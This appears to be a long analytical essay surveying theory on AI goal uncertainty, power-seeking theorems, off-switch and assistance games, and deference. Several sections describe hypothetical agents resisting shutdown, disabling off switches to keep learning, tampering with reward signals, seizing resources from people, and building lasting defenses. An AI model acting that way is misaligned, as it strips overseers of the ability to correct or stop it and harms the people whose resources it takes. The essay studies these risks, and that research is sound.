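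The paper proposes a measure with the same form as V(A). For each utility function that someone might eventually choose, the measure takes the expected utility the person could achieve by trying, then averages these values, weighted by the probability of each choice. Useless options and states that the person can't reach on purpose add nothing. The paper distinguishes this from maximizing a weighted average of the utility functions, which an agent would do if it could learn nothing more.

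Its demonstration uses Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. Each box must go to a target of its own color, but some boxes hide their color for the first two steps. A small agent learned to wait beside such a box instead of making a push it couldn't undo.

In another example, a helper has five steps to move a box that a human will later need. If the helper pushes it into a large room, the human will have eight places to put it. A corridor allows only two or three, but it contains the targets. Counting reachable states favors the large room, while the proposed measure favors the corridor.

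An AI that maximizes this measure has a reason to take resources from people if the measure covers the AI's own future options, but a reason to leave resources with them if it covers people's options. The intended measure is human empowerment, though according to the paper, this may be difficult to distinguish from AI empowerment in practice. The paper also describes a risk that an AI could steer people toward choosing a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

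### Theorems about randomly drawn goals

Mathematical work on whether AI agents will seek power uses similar averages over goals, but it began with an agent that knows its goal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and what it can do in each region depends on the resources it puts there. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states.

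A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and yields some extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it get a better result elsewhere than it could without outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, the result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

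They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can permanently scramble a bit to gain a unit of energy, and use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, the agent scrambles all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. But once it has no 0s left to change, more energy is useless. The theorem therefore implies endless demand for resources only if more resources can always improve something, which is what non-satiation means.

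Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider many possible goals. They use Markov decision processes, which represent an environment as a set of states with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number. The power of a state is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of the reward that an optimal agent could get after starting there:

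POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the best achievable total reward, R(s) is the reward for the starting state, and γ is the discount rate, which sets how much future rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward that the agent can't influence. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state in which the agent is permanently shut down has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

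In the main example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left with one place to stay, or enter a room on the right with two. If a reward function makes going left best, swapping the rewards of matching places in the two rooms makes going right best. So whatever the rewards are, going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of them as going left.

A related theorem shows that agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to end up where there are more places to stay, and so to avoid shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens this result for the same example, from at least half of the rearrangements to at least three-quarters. The example has four places where an agent could stay forever, and only one of them is shutdown.

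Each agent in these theorems knows its goal from the start, so only the observer is uncertain. Apart from scaling, POWER also equals what a single uncertain agent would expect to achieve if it had to choose a position now and would learn its reward function on arrival, but the two averages match only in that case. An agent that already knows its goal has no use for the average. An agent that will never learn its goal expects a reward of 1/2 everywhere, so it is indifferent between shutdown and a room with two places to stay. Learning its goal before choosing between the two places would raise its expected reward in the room to 2/3.

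Even when the averages coincide, an uncertain agent may act differently from most agents with known goals. Turner and colleagues note that seeking POWER is sometimes a detour for most reward functions, because POWER depends on the mean reward rather than the median. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals. Going to a nearby town is better by 1 point for nine of them, and going to a distant warehouse is better by 20 points for the tenth. Nine out of ten agents with known goals would go to the town. An agent that will learn its goal only on arrival should go to the warehouse, because that gains 2 points in expectation and gives up only 0.9.

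Tarsney proves similar results without assuming rewards for each state. His agents make a finite series of choices, some followed by chance events, and care about the final outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). If one path offers every lottery that a second path offers and some more, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the first path.

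The preference becomes almost certain if the larger set surrounds the smaller one, so that the agent could improve any lottery in the smaller set by shifting a little probability toward an outcome it likes. The agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set. Tarsney suggests that general-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power can have this effect, though he acknowledges that this is highly idealized.

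Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of possibilities contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can reliably predict what agents with random goals will do. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12.

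An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the path that lets it rule that outcome out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.92. If it is happy with only one outcome, it should take the path that makes that outcome more likely, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't predict which path an agent will choose. But an agent unsure of its own goal can use its credences to calculate the expected utility of each path.

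Tarsney expects power to be a better predictor of an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless it had to give up too much to get it or already expected to do very well without it. He expects power to be a much weaker predictor in a world with many powerful agents.

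### Doubts about the theorems

Gallow reaches a more skeptical conclusion by allowing agents to care about how they reach an outcome. An agent may then value getting rich by working differently from getting rich by robbing a bank, so the two count as different outcomes. He assumes that an observer expects every outcome to satisfy the agent equally well, considers satisfaction above and below that average equally likely, and treats the outcomes as independent. In a single decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if one would bring it more resources.

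When an agent has more than two acts to choose from and its desires follow a normal distribution, it is biased toward acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a risky act is an average over many outcomes, so it tends to fall in the middle and is less often the highest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 percent. The effect is modest, and it may discourage an agent from improving its own mind, because the results are hard to predict.

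Agents also tend to choose acts that leave them more choices later. Suppose an agent sees one of ten prizes each day and must either take it and end the game or wait for the next one. If its desires are independent draws from one distribution, the first prize is its favorite only one time in ten, so it waits 90 percent of the time.

But keeping choices available differs from staying alive or acquiring resources. Gallow imagines a game where an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play, because most plans begin with playing. Gallow also finds that agents are often biased toward preserving their desires, as Bostrom predicted, but finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, new technology or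 resources.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, questions what it means for an act to be best for "most" rearrangements of rewards. If this describes the agent's own reasoning, it is irrelevant, because the agent maximizes expected reward using its own credences, not rearranged ones. If it describes an observer's ignorance, it assumes that designers could easily have given the agent a very different goal. That assumption needs an argument, because designers choose goals deliberately. In the universe of bits, for example, they could give a high weight to the region where humans live, and the agent would then bring resources into it.

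Counting rearrangements can also lead to absurd conclusions. Thorstad describes an agent that can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. In three-quarters of the ways to rearrange the true moral values of these acts, helping is not the best act. That gives no reason to expect anything other than help from an agent with even moderate moral understanding and motivation.

He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. The reasoning that predicts agents will avoid shutdown also implies that most of them would enter Dreamland. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if agents would not enter because one sheep-counting state is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to their behavior.

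Suppose an agent can either shut down or choose among 1,000 states. If the states' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best state has an expected reward of 0.999. If all 1,000 states always have the same reward, the expected reward is 0.5, the same as for shutdown. An agent unsure of its own goal should use the second figure if it expects every candidate interpretation of that goal to give all these states the same reward.

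The theorems provide the weakest evidence on whether agents would take resources from others. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Tarsney points out that power needn't be scarce. If everyone in a group will accept any pizza topping that someone suggests, each of them has absolute power over the order.

### Whether the tail matters

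None of these results needs a heavy tail. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use no probability distribution over goals. The rearrangement argument of Turner and colleagues works for any distribution, even one that puts all its probability on a single reward function. Tarsney's argument needs symmetry between outcomes, and Gallow derives the bias against leaving things to chance from a normal distribution, which has thin tails. Most of this work relies on symmetry where the argument for unbounded demand relies on a heavy tail. Symmetry gives agents a reason to keep options open, but it doesn't show that dividing resources into small shares makes an agent want more of them.

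Learning the goal before spending any resources can remove the effect of a heavy tail. In the one-unit model with s = 1.1, covering half the agent's credence took about 580 units. An agent that will learn its goal in time needs only one unit, however long the list of interpretations is, because it can give that unit to the right one. This calculation and the others below are not from a published source.

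A heavy tail still matters if less likely interpretations require more resources. In the earlier example, where s = 2 and each interpretation requires as many units as its rank, covering the first 44 took 990 units. An agent that will learn its goal needs only 44 units, enough for the one that requires the most. The marginal value of resources also falls faster for this agent, with η = 2 instead of 1.5. But if each interpretation is half as likely as the one before and requires twice as much, learning the goal in time only halves the resources needed for the same coverage, and η is 2 either way.

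The heaviness of the tail can also affect how much an agent gains from keeping more options open. The table shows the average score of the best option when scores are drawn independently from a distribution with mean 1. The power law has a tail index of 2.

| Options kept open | Uniform between 0 and 2 | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
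| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 9.8 | 89 |

With n options open, the value of one more falls roughly as n^(−2) for the uniform distribution, n^(−1) for the exponential and n^(−1/2) for the power law. If each option costs one unit of resources, these correspond to η = 2, 1 and 0.5. Even bounded scores produce slowly falling demand, but a heavy tail makes the demand much stronger and removes the ceiling on what the agent can gain. The tail here describes how good the best outcomes might be, not how credence is spread over interpretations. Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER excludes such tails by requiring bounded rewards. The figures also depend on the options being independent. If all 10,000 options always had the same score, every entry in the last row would be 1.

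## Learning the goal, asking, or holding back

An agent that learns its goal in time may need few resources, so the argument for unbounded demand depends on its fifth premise, that the agent has no easy way to resolve its uncertainty. Many alignment researchers expect uncertainty to have the opposite effect. They hope an agent that knows it may be wrong about its goal will ask people what they want and let them stop it.

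Peter Eckersley stated this hope as two conjectures at the end of *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disable or disempower other agents, unless someone has tuned those objectives very intricately to preserve everyone else. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do this unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

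The support for both is informal. Eckersley reasons that an agent sure of the best outcome has a motive to remove anyone who might prevent it, while an unsure agent is more likely to tolerate other people's choices. He adds that totalitarian movements have often rested on claims of moral certainty. His theorems instead concern how uncertain an agent must be about ethics. If n plausible principles together rank outcomes in a circle, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong about its part of the ranking. With four principles, at least one has at least a 25 percent chance of being wrong. This is a reason to build uncertain agents, but it doesn't show how they will treat people.

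The two conjectures contradict each other for an expected-value maximizer that can learn nothing more. Such an agent acts exactly like one that is certain of the average of its goals. If that average is open-ended, the first conjecture predicts that the agent will disempower others, and the second predicts that it won't. Both could still be true of agents that keep learning or that use a different decision rule. Eckersley suggests a rule under which the agent takes the option most likely to be best only if it beats the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision.

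The exception in the second conjecture may also apply more broadly than it appears to, because anyone who uses land or energy is a mild threat to every objective that requires them.

### Deferring to a human

The best-developed model of a restrained agent is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In this game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it sees someone reach for coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

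In their example, a robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of either. Its user values a paperclip at θ points and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot starts out thinking that θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It should make 50 of each, for 50 points, because 90 of one kind would be worth only 45 on average. But suppose it first watches her make two items. She makes two staples if θ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two-thirds, and one of each otherwise. A robot that sees two staples should act as if θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples, worth 75 points on average.

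Based on the example's numbers, watching her raises the robot's expected score from 50 to 66.7, averaged over all values of θ. Knowing θ exactly would raise it only to 67.8. Without watching, the robot would need a third more production capacity to reach 66.7.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same researchers then asked whether such a robot would let people turn it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the machine told to do what is good is about to drain a marsh to build a hospital. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the project is worth 10 points to the person in charge, and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −12 because she cares more about the marsh. Acting at once has an expected value of 3.4, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting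 has an expected value of 7, because she will allow the project only if it is good by her standards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human decides rationally, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The proof is essentially the standard result that free information never hurts a decision-maker. If the robot is certain whether the action is good for her, waiting has no benefit, and it is worse than the best alternative if she might make a mistake.

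Mistakes matter more as the robot grows more confident. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting in the marsh example is worth 7 − 10.6e, which beats acting at once as long as e is below 34 percent. If the machine were 95 percent sure that the hospital was good, she could be wrong only 6 percent of the time before it did better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

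σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where π′ measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty therefore strengthens the incentive only if her decisions track what is good for her.

A heavy tail can make an agent more willing to ask. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that draining the marsh is worth −10 million points, perhaps because of a species nobody has studied, the expected value of acting at once falls to about −6.6. Waiting is still worth about 7 if she would recognize the problem. Unlikely but very bad interpretations therefore favor restraint, at least when someone else can tell whether they are true.

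Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find, however, that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Too much uncertainty makes it ineffective, so designers can't simply make it as unsure as possible. This loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar conclusions in a richer setting, where the human tells the robot some of her preferences and the robot estimates the rest from them. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot can leave the switch enabled only if it represents its own uncertainty. The result assumes that both sides know the robot's starting beliefs, which is unlikely in practice, according to the paper.

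None of this limits how many resources a deferential agent wants. It might propose acquiring more every day, but someone else's power to refuse limits what it acquires.

### An answer or a larger budget

Suppose an agent has ten equally likely goals, and one unit of resources fully satisfies any of them. It needs ten units to be sure of success if it doesn't know which goal is right, but only one if it does. Asking someone who knows the right goal therefore saves it nine units, so it should ask whenever it would give up less by asking than by acquiring those nine units.

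This comparison also holds for goals that can never be fully satisfied. If N equally likely goals share the same diminishing returns, an agent that is uncertain of its goal and has a budget of R does as well as one that knows its goal and has R/N. Learning the goal is therefore worth as much as multiplying the budget by N. With ten goals, an agent would give up as much as 90 percent of its budget to learn which is the right one. As its budget grows, it needs ever more extra resources to match the benefit of learning the goal, while the amount it takes to ask may stay the same.

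An agent gains nothing by asking, however, if it already has enough for every goal. In the first example, an agent with ten units can satisfy all ten goals. Such an agent has no reason to consult people, but it also has no reason to take more from them.

The contrast is larger for long lists. By a result from information theory, the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one item on a list is at least the entropy of the credences in bits, and less than that entropy plus one. The table applies this to the earlier model in which each interpretation needs one unit. The last row uses the simplicity prior described earlier, with the list starting at i = 2. These are calculations, not published results.

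| Credences | Units to cover half | Units to cover 99% | Average questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally likely | 500 | 990 | 10 |
| Power law, s = 2 | 1 | 61 | 2.4 to 3.4 |
| Power law, s = 1.1 | 580 | 6 × 10^19 | 18.4 to 19.4 |
| Simplicity prior, 1/(i · (log i)²) | 2 | 4 × 10^20 | infinite |

At s = 1.1, covering nearly all the credence would take more units than there are stars in the Milky Way, but finding the right interpretation would take about 19 well-chosen questions on average. So a heavy tail alone doesn't make uncertainty hard to resolve. The average number of questions is infinite only in the last row, where any single interpretation takes a finite number to find but long searches are too common for the average to be finite.

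But each question has to divide the remaining credence roughly in half, so one might be whether the right account of "good" lies in some set of a billion accounts, which no one could answer. A real agent would have to rely on questions that people can answer and on what it can learn by watching them.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tested how much an assistant can learn about a person's goal by watching. Their assistant helps someone build a house in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

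An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by training a network to predict the goal and the human's actions, then using a search algorithm to plan with those predictions. Working with a simulated human, this assistant built about 27 percent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. It also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

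This is good evidence that an agent can still act when it has a vast number of possible goals. Houses resemble one another, and some useful work, such as digging a foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan. But accounts of "good" may have less in common than houses do, and nobody has a complete account to work from.

Learning can also create its own demand for resources. In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a LessWrong post about agents with uncertain goals, the post's author warns against an agent that values information too highly. It might commit a whole galaxy to studying ever finer details of human preferences, or take people apart atom by atom. Suppose that after an agent has used E units on research, it still has a 1/E chance of pursuing the wrong goal. The next unit of research is worth about 1/E², so demand falls slowly, with η = 2. Even if the right goal takes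 only one unit to achieve, the agent can use all the resources it can get searching for that goal.

### When the agent has nothing left to ask

Deference in the off-switch game depends on the human knowing something the robot doesn't. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable AI could avoid deferring. Suppose an AI gives equal credence to three utility functions and is pursuing the first when its programmers walk toward the off switch. It infers that the first is wrong. It could score at most 100 points on the right function, and its best compromise between the remaining two would score 50 on either. If people would score 60 by pursuing the right function themselves, the AI should let them switch it off.

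But it may have another option. It could avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. Even if the study used up 10 points, this would score 90, which is better than 60. The possibility of learning later therefore gives the AI a reason to resist now. (The scores are only illustrative.)

Making the AI believe that it can't learn its goal from people's behavior doesn't help, because it would then have no reason to trust their decision to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, in which the robot can learn only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore counts the agent's sources of information among the conditions for deference, along with well-calibrated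 uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

Losing deference this way is dangerous mainly if the AI has learned the wrong goal. Arbital accepts that a learning procedure certain to arrive at people's true values would solve most of the problem, but says nobody knows how to write one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color, and is unsure only about the color. The AI has good reason to ask people which color they prefer, but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

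*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small mistake can produce such an agent. An AI can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action yields either 2 points or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, in which case the AI values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. It expects either 2 points or 54, both better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

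A shutdown order doesn't stop the faulty AI either, because it treats the order as evidence about θ, and no value of θ would lead it to stop. In 5 percent of all cases it loses the human 50 points, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human could hope to gain in the rest. Hard-coding the AI to obey shutdown orders gets the human 0.9 points on average, but only if the AI can't avoid the situations in which the order would take effect, because the faulty version avoids them whenever it can.

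*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalizes the worry with a proof about agents that only maximize expected reward under their beliefs. In its setting, shutting down gives zero reward forever, while tampering with the reward signal gives a constant reward more than twice any legitimate reward. Uncertainty about the state of the world gives such an agent no reason to prefer shutting down.

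Carey concludes that an AI would defer reliably only if it were uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. This makes it harder to rely on uncertainty to restrain agents. A short list of possible goals takes few resources to investigate but may leave out the right one. Lengthening the list enough to be safe increases the chance that it has the heavy tail that makes learning resource-intensive and keeps the agent wanting more resources.

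The fifth premise no longer holds for an agent that has learned all it can. If the agent has settled on one goal, uncertainty no longer adds to its demand for resources, and it may want very few. But it also has no reason to defer to people, so their safety depends entirely on which goal it settled on.

### When the doubt never resolves

Assistance games assume that the human has a utility function for the robot to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that no such function exists if human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them.

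Incommensurable values can weaken an agent's deference even before it runs out of questions. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who repeatedly chooses between two options she can't compare. She may pick at random, so her choice may change from one day to the next. A robot that assumes she always has a preference will take these changes for mistakes and trust her less. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want robots to allow for incomplete preferences. They would also give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task, so that obeying it doesn't depend on how the robot weighs its goals.

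In 2019, Armstrong proposed an agent whose goal would always remain vague. People would give it their best description of what they value and an estimate of how wrong that description might be. In one example, a robot crossing a room knows that it must not run over a baby. If it treats the baby as just one example of the things people care about, it will also steer around most of the unfamiliar objects on the floor.

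The cryptographer Wei Dai asked whether the vagueness would ever go away. If it didn't, Dai objected, the agent would waste astronomical amounts of resources on values that people might have held but don't. It might also obstruct people's efforts to work out their own values, because the results could differ from the blend it was pursuing. People could avoid this by shutting the agent down in time, but then most of the safety would come from being able to shut it down.

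Armstrong answered that the vagueness would never fully resolve, and that the waste could be worth accepting to avoid the disaster of maximizing a single wrong goal. He thought this especially likely if human values have diminishing returns to resources, as he believes they do.

Whether he is right about the waste depends on how fast those returns diminish. Suppose an agent controls the Milky Way's hundred billion star systems and devotes one-millionth of them, or 100,000, to the values people hold. The table uses standard formulas to give the value of that share as a percentage of what people would get from all the systems. The last column repeats the calculation for an agent that has only a million systems and devotes one of them to those values. The first small amount of resources has the same value in every row, and returns begin to diminish noticeably at about one star system.

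| How returns diminish | One-millionth of 100 billion systems | One-millionth of a million systems |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (η = 0) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Power law, η = 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 45% | 5% |
| Power law, η = 2 | 99.999% | 50% |
| Exponentially (CARA) | practically 100% | 63% |

If human values are linear in resources, Dai is right and nearly everything is lost. If η is 2 or more and the budget is galactic, people lose almost nothing. In between, the loss depends heavily on the absolute size of the share.

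The table also assumes the true goal's share of resources. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* points out that a credence of one in a million doesn't guarantee a share of one-millionth. Credence sets the rate at which an agent trades one goal against another, and the agent might sacrifice the true goal completely for the others unless that goal has more than half the credence. Armstrong replied that this holds only when the true goal is roughly linear in resources. Suppose the agent gives the true goal a credence of one in a million and the rest to a single rival, and both have the same kind of returns. The true goal then gets nothing at η = 0, one-millionth at η = 1 and about a thousandth at η = 2. With steeply diminishing returns, people therefore get a larger share of the resources and also need fewer of them.

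But the same steepness also makes the agent want more. With a million equally likely interpretations and η = 2, it would keep acquiring resources until it had a thousand times as much as an agent with no doubts about its goal. Armstrong's answer is therefore more reassuring about how an agent with a vague goal would use a galaxy than about whether it would try to take one. His answer also doesn't address Dai's other worry, because an agent that wants to protect its blend of values still has a reason to interfere with people who are clarifying their own.

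### Planning for the worst plausible case

An agent could also respond to uncertainty about its goal by judging each plan by how badly it might turn out. This pessimism doesn't by itself limit the agent's demand for resources. For instance, an agent that maximizes a plan's lowest score under any interpretation of its goal still wants more resources, unless some interpretation it takes seriously counts acquiring more as bad.

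In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an idealized agent that always considers such a possibility. The agent assigns credences to many models of the world, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. Starting with the most likely model, it adds models in order of credence until the set holds more than a fraction β of the total credence, such as 95 percent. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under the model in the set that is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

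Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, who may be a human. At each step, it randomly picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor, in proportion to its credences, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate is sufficiently higher than its worst-case estimate of how well it would do itself, it lets the mentor choose the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls toward zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

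Their main safety result is that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event that has not yet happened in its history, though the mentor might. Designers don't have to describe the event or know that it is dangerous.

The proof pairs the true model of the world with a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before the event can't distinguish the two, so the second model's credence stays a fixed proportion of the true model's. If β is high enough to include the second model, any plan that causes the event at the next step has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks its mentor. The agent remains cautious even as it gradually stops asking its mentor questions, whereas a robot in an assistance game no longer has a reason to defer once it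 has learned all it can.

Applied to resources, the theorem could limit how much an agent takes, even if the agent still wants more. Suppose the agent and its mentor have never controlled more than $1 billion. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never exceed that amount before its mentor did, however useful the extra money might otherwise be. But the theorem gives no protection against the agent taking resources in a way its mentor has already shown it.

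Cohen and Hutter also suggest, informally, how pessimism might deal with uncertainty about what the reward means. An agent might be unsure whether its reward is the number people type on a keyboard or those people's satisfaction. An expected-value maximizer might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimist that takes both models seriously would expect seizing the keyboard to score badly if the reward is satisfaction, so it would leave the keyboard alone. They stress that this is a motivation for pessimism, not a proof.

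The first cost of so much caution is computation. The probability that the agent respects a precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is its initial credence in the true model and c is the twin's credence as a fraction of that. If w is one in a billion and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1 percent by this formula requires 1 − β to be at most 10^−14. If the agent's credences follow a power law with s = 2, it would have to check each plan against about 6 × 10^13 models. At s = 1.1, it would need more than 10^139. Letting the mentor act for a long time first could raise w considerably, but Cohen and Hutter's general agent remains intractable, and their results don't say how long it takes to match the mentor.

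The other drawback is that the agent never tries some useful things, because the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If an agent is too pessimistic to be the first to seize a power grid, it could also be too pessimistic to be the first to eradicate a disease, unless its mentor took the decisive step.

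## Doubt about whether a limited goal has been met

An agent can know exactly what its goal is and still be unsure whether it has met it. A machine told to paint one car red has a small, clear goal, but its camera might be faulty, or somebody might repaint the car next week.

Doubts like these are why Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips could go on counting them. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he calls the danger "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI with even a modest goal turns most resources into infrastructure, to people's detriment. In the red car example from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the AI spends extra energy making sure that the car is red and building defenses so that nobody can ever paint it blue. This argument requires only a goal that the AI is never certain it has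 achieved or one that it wants to protect forever, not an insatiable goal.

This machine already knows what people meant, so asking them wouldn't help. The mathematics is similar, but a list of ways the machine could have failed replaces the list of interpretations, and the machine uses resources to rule them out. More resources will nearly always be slightly useful for some further check, a property called non-satiation. How much the machine would give up for that check depends on how quickly its doubt shrinks as it keeps checking.

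### How fast doubt shrinks

Suppose success is worth one point, and the machine initially thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the car isn't red. It inspects the car repeatedly and finds it red each time. If the machine knows that every check independently catches nine mistakes out of ten, its doubt falls exponentially, by a factor of about ten with each check.

Now suppose the machine doesn't know how good its checks are, and thinks the fraction of mistakes they catch, d, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that a mistake would survive n checks is then

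∫₀¹ (1 − d)ⁿ dd = 1/(n + 1),

which is a power law. After many clean inspections, most of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the inspections are nearly useless. In general, if doubt falls as n^(−k), the value of another check falls as n^(−k−1), so η = k + 1. Here η is 2.

The table shows how many checks the machine makes before another would not be worth making. In the last row, the machine thinks there is an even chance that its checks catch fewer than one mistake in a thousand, which makes η equal to 1.1. The figures are calculations from this model, not published results.

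| What the machine believes about its checks | Cost per check: a millionth of a point | A billionth | A trillionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each catches nine mistakes in ten | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Equally likely to catch any fraction | 99 | 3,161 | about 100,000 |
| Probably almost useless | about 510 | about 270,000 | about 145 million |

When each check takes a thousandth of the resources it did before, the first machine makes three more checks, the second makes about 32 times as many, and the third makes over 500 times as many. So a heavy tail can again make demand fall slowly, this time when the machine has a single goal that it fully understands.

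Some doubts about whether a goal has been met don't make an agent want more resources. Bostrom pointed out that an AI might always give some probability to having hallucinated its paperclips. But if every later check would be part of the same hallucination, checking can't reduce that probability, and the AI has no reason to spend resources on it. The doubt increases the AI's demand for resources only if better instruments or more computing power might expose the error.

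Defending the car can require many more resources than checking it, because the defense has to last. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody repaints the car, and each unit of resources used to guard it that year cuts the chance tenfold. If each unit lowers the machine's score by a billionth of a point, the machine uses seven units a year. Keeping the car red for a million years then takes seven million units, even though each year's risk falls exponentially with the number of units used. A wall that lasted for centuries would reduce the total.

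Rivals are harder to plan for than vandals. The supplement gives the example of an AI building defenses in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now. These defenses might work only if they are stronger than the aliens' weapons. If the chance that the aliens' strength exceeds x falls as a power law, the value of further defenses also falls slowly, but nobody has evidence about the shape of that distribution.

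### Deadlines, charges and the risk of a takeover

A limit on time can make a limit on size more effective. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing technology would be irrational for this AI, because either would delay the milk.

This works well until the AI has delivered the milk. If there is a small chance that the milk went to the wrong house, checking could still shorten your expected wait, so the AI has a reason to keep checking. A deadline removes that reason, because if the goal is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, nothing the AI does after that can change whether it succeeded. The AI could still take any resources that would be useful within those ten minutes, which might be a lot for a very powerful AI. *Superintelligence 12* makes the more cautious claim that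 short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve reduce the value of long-term investments in infrastructure relative to direct work.

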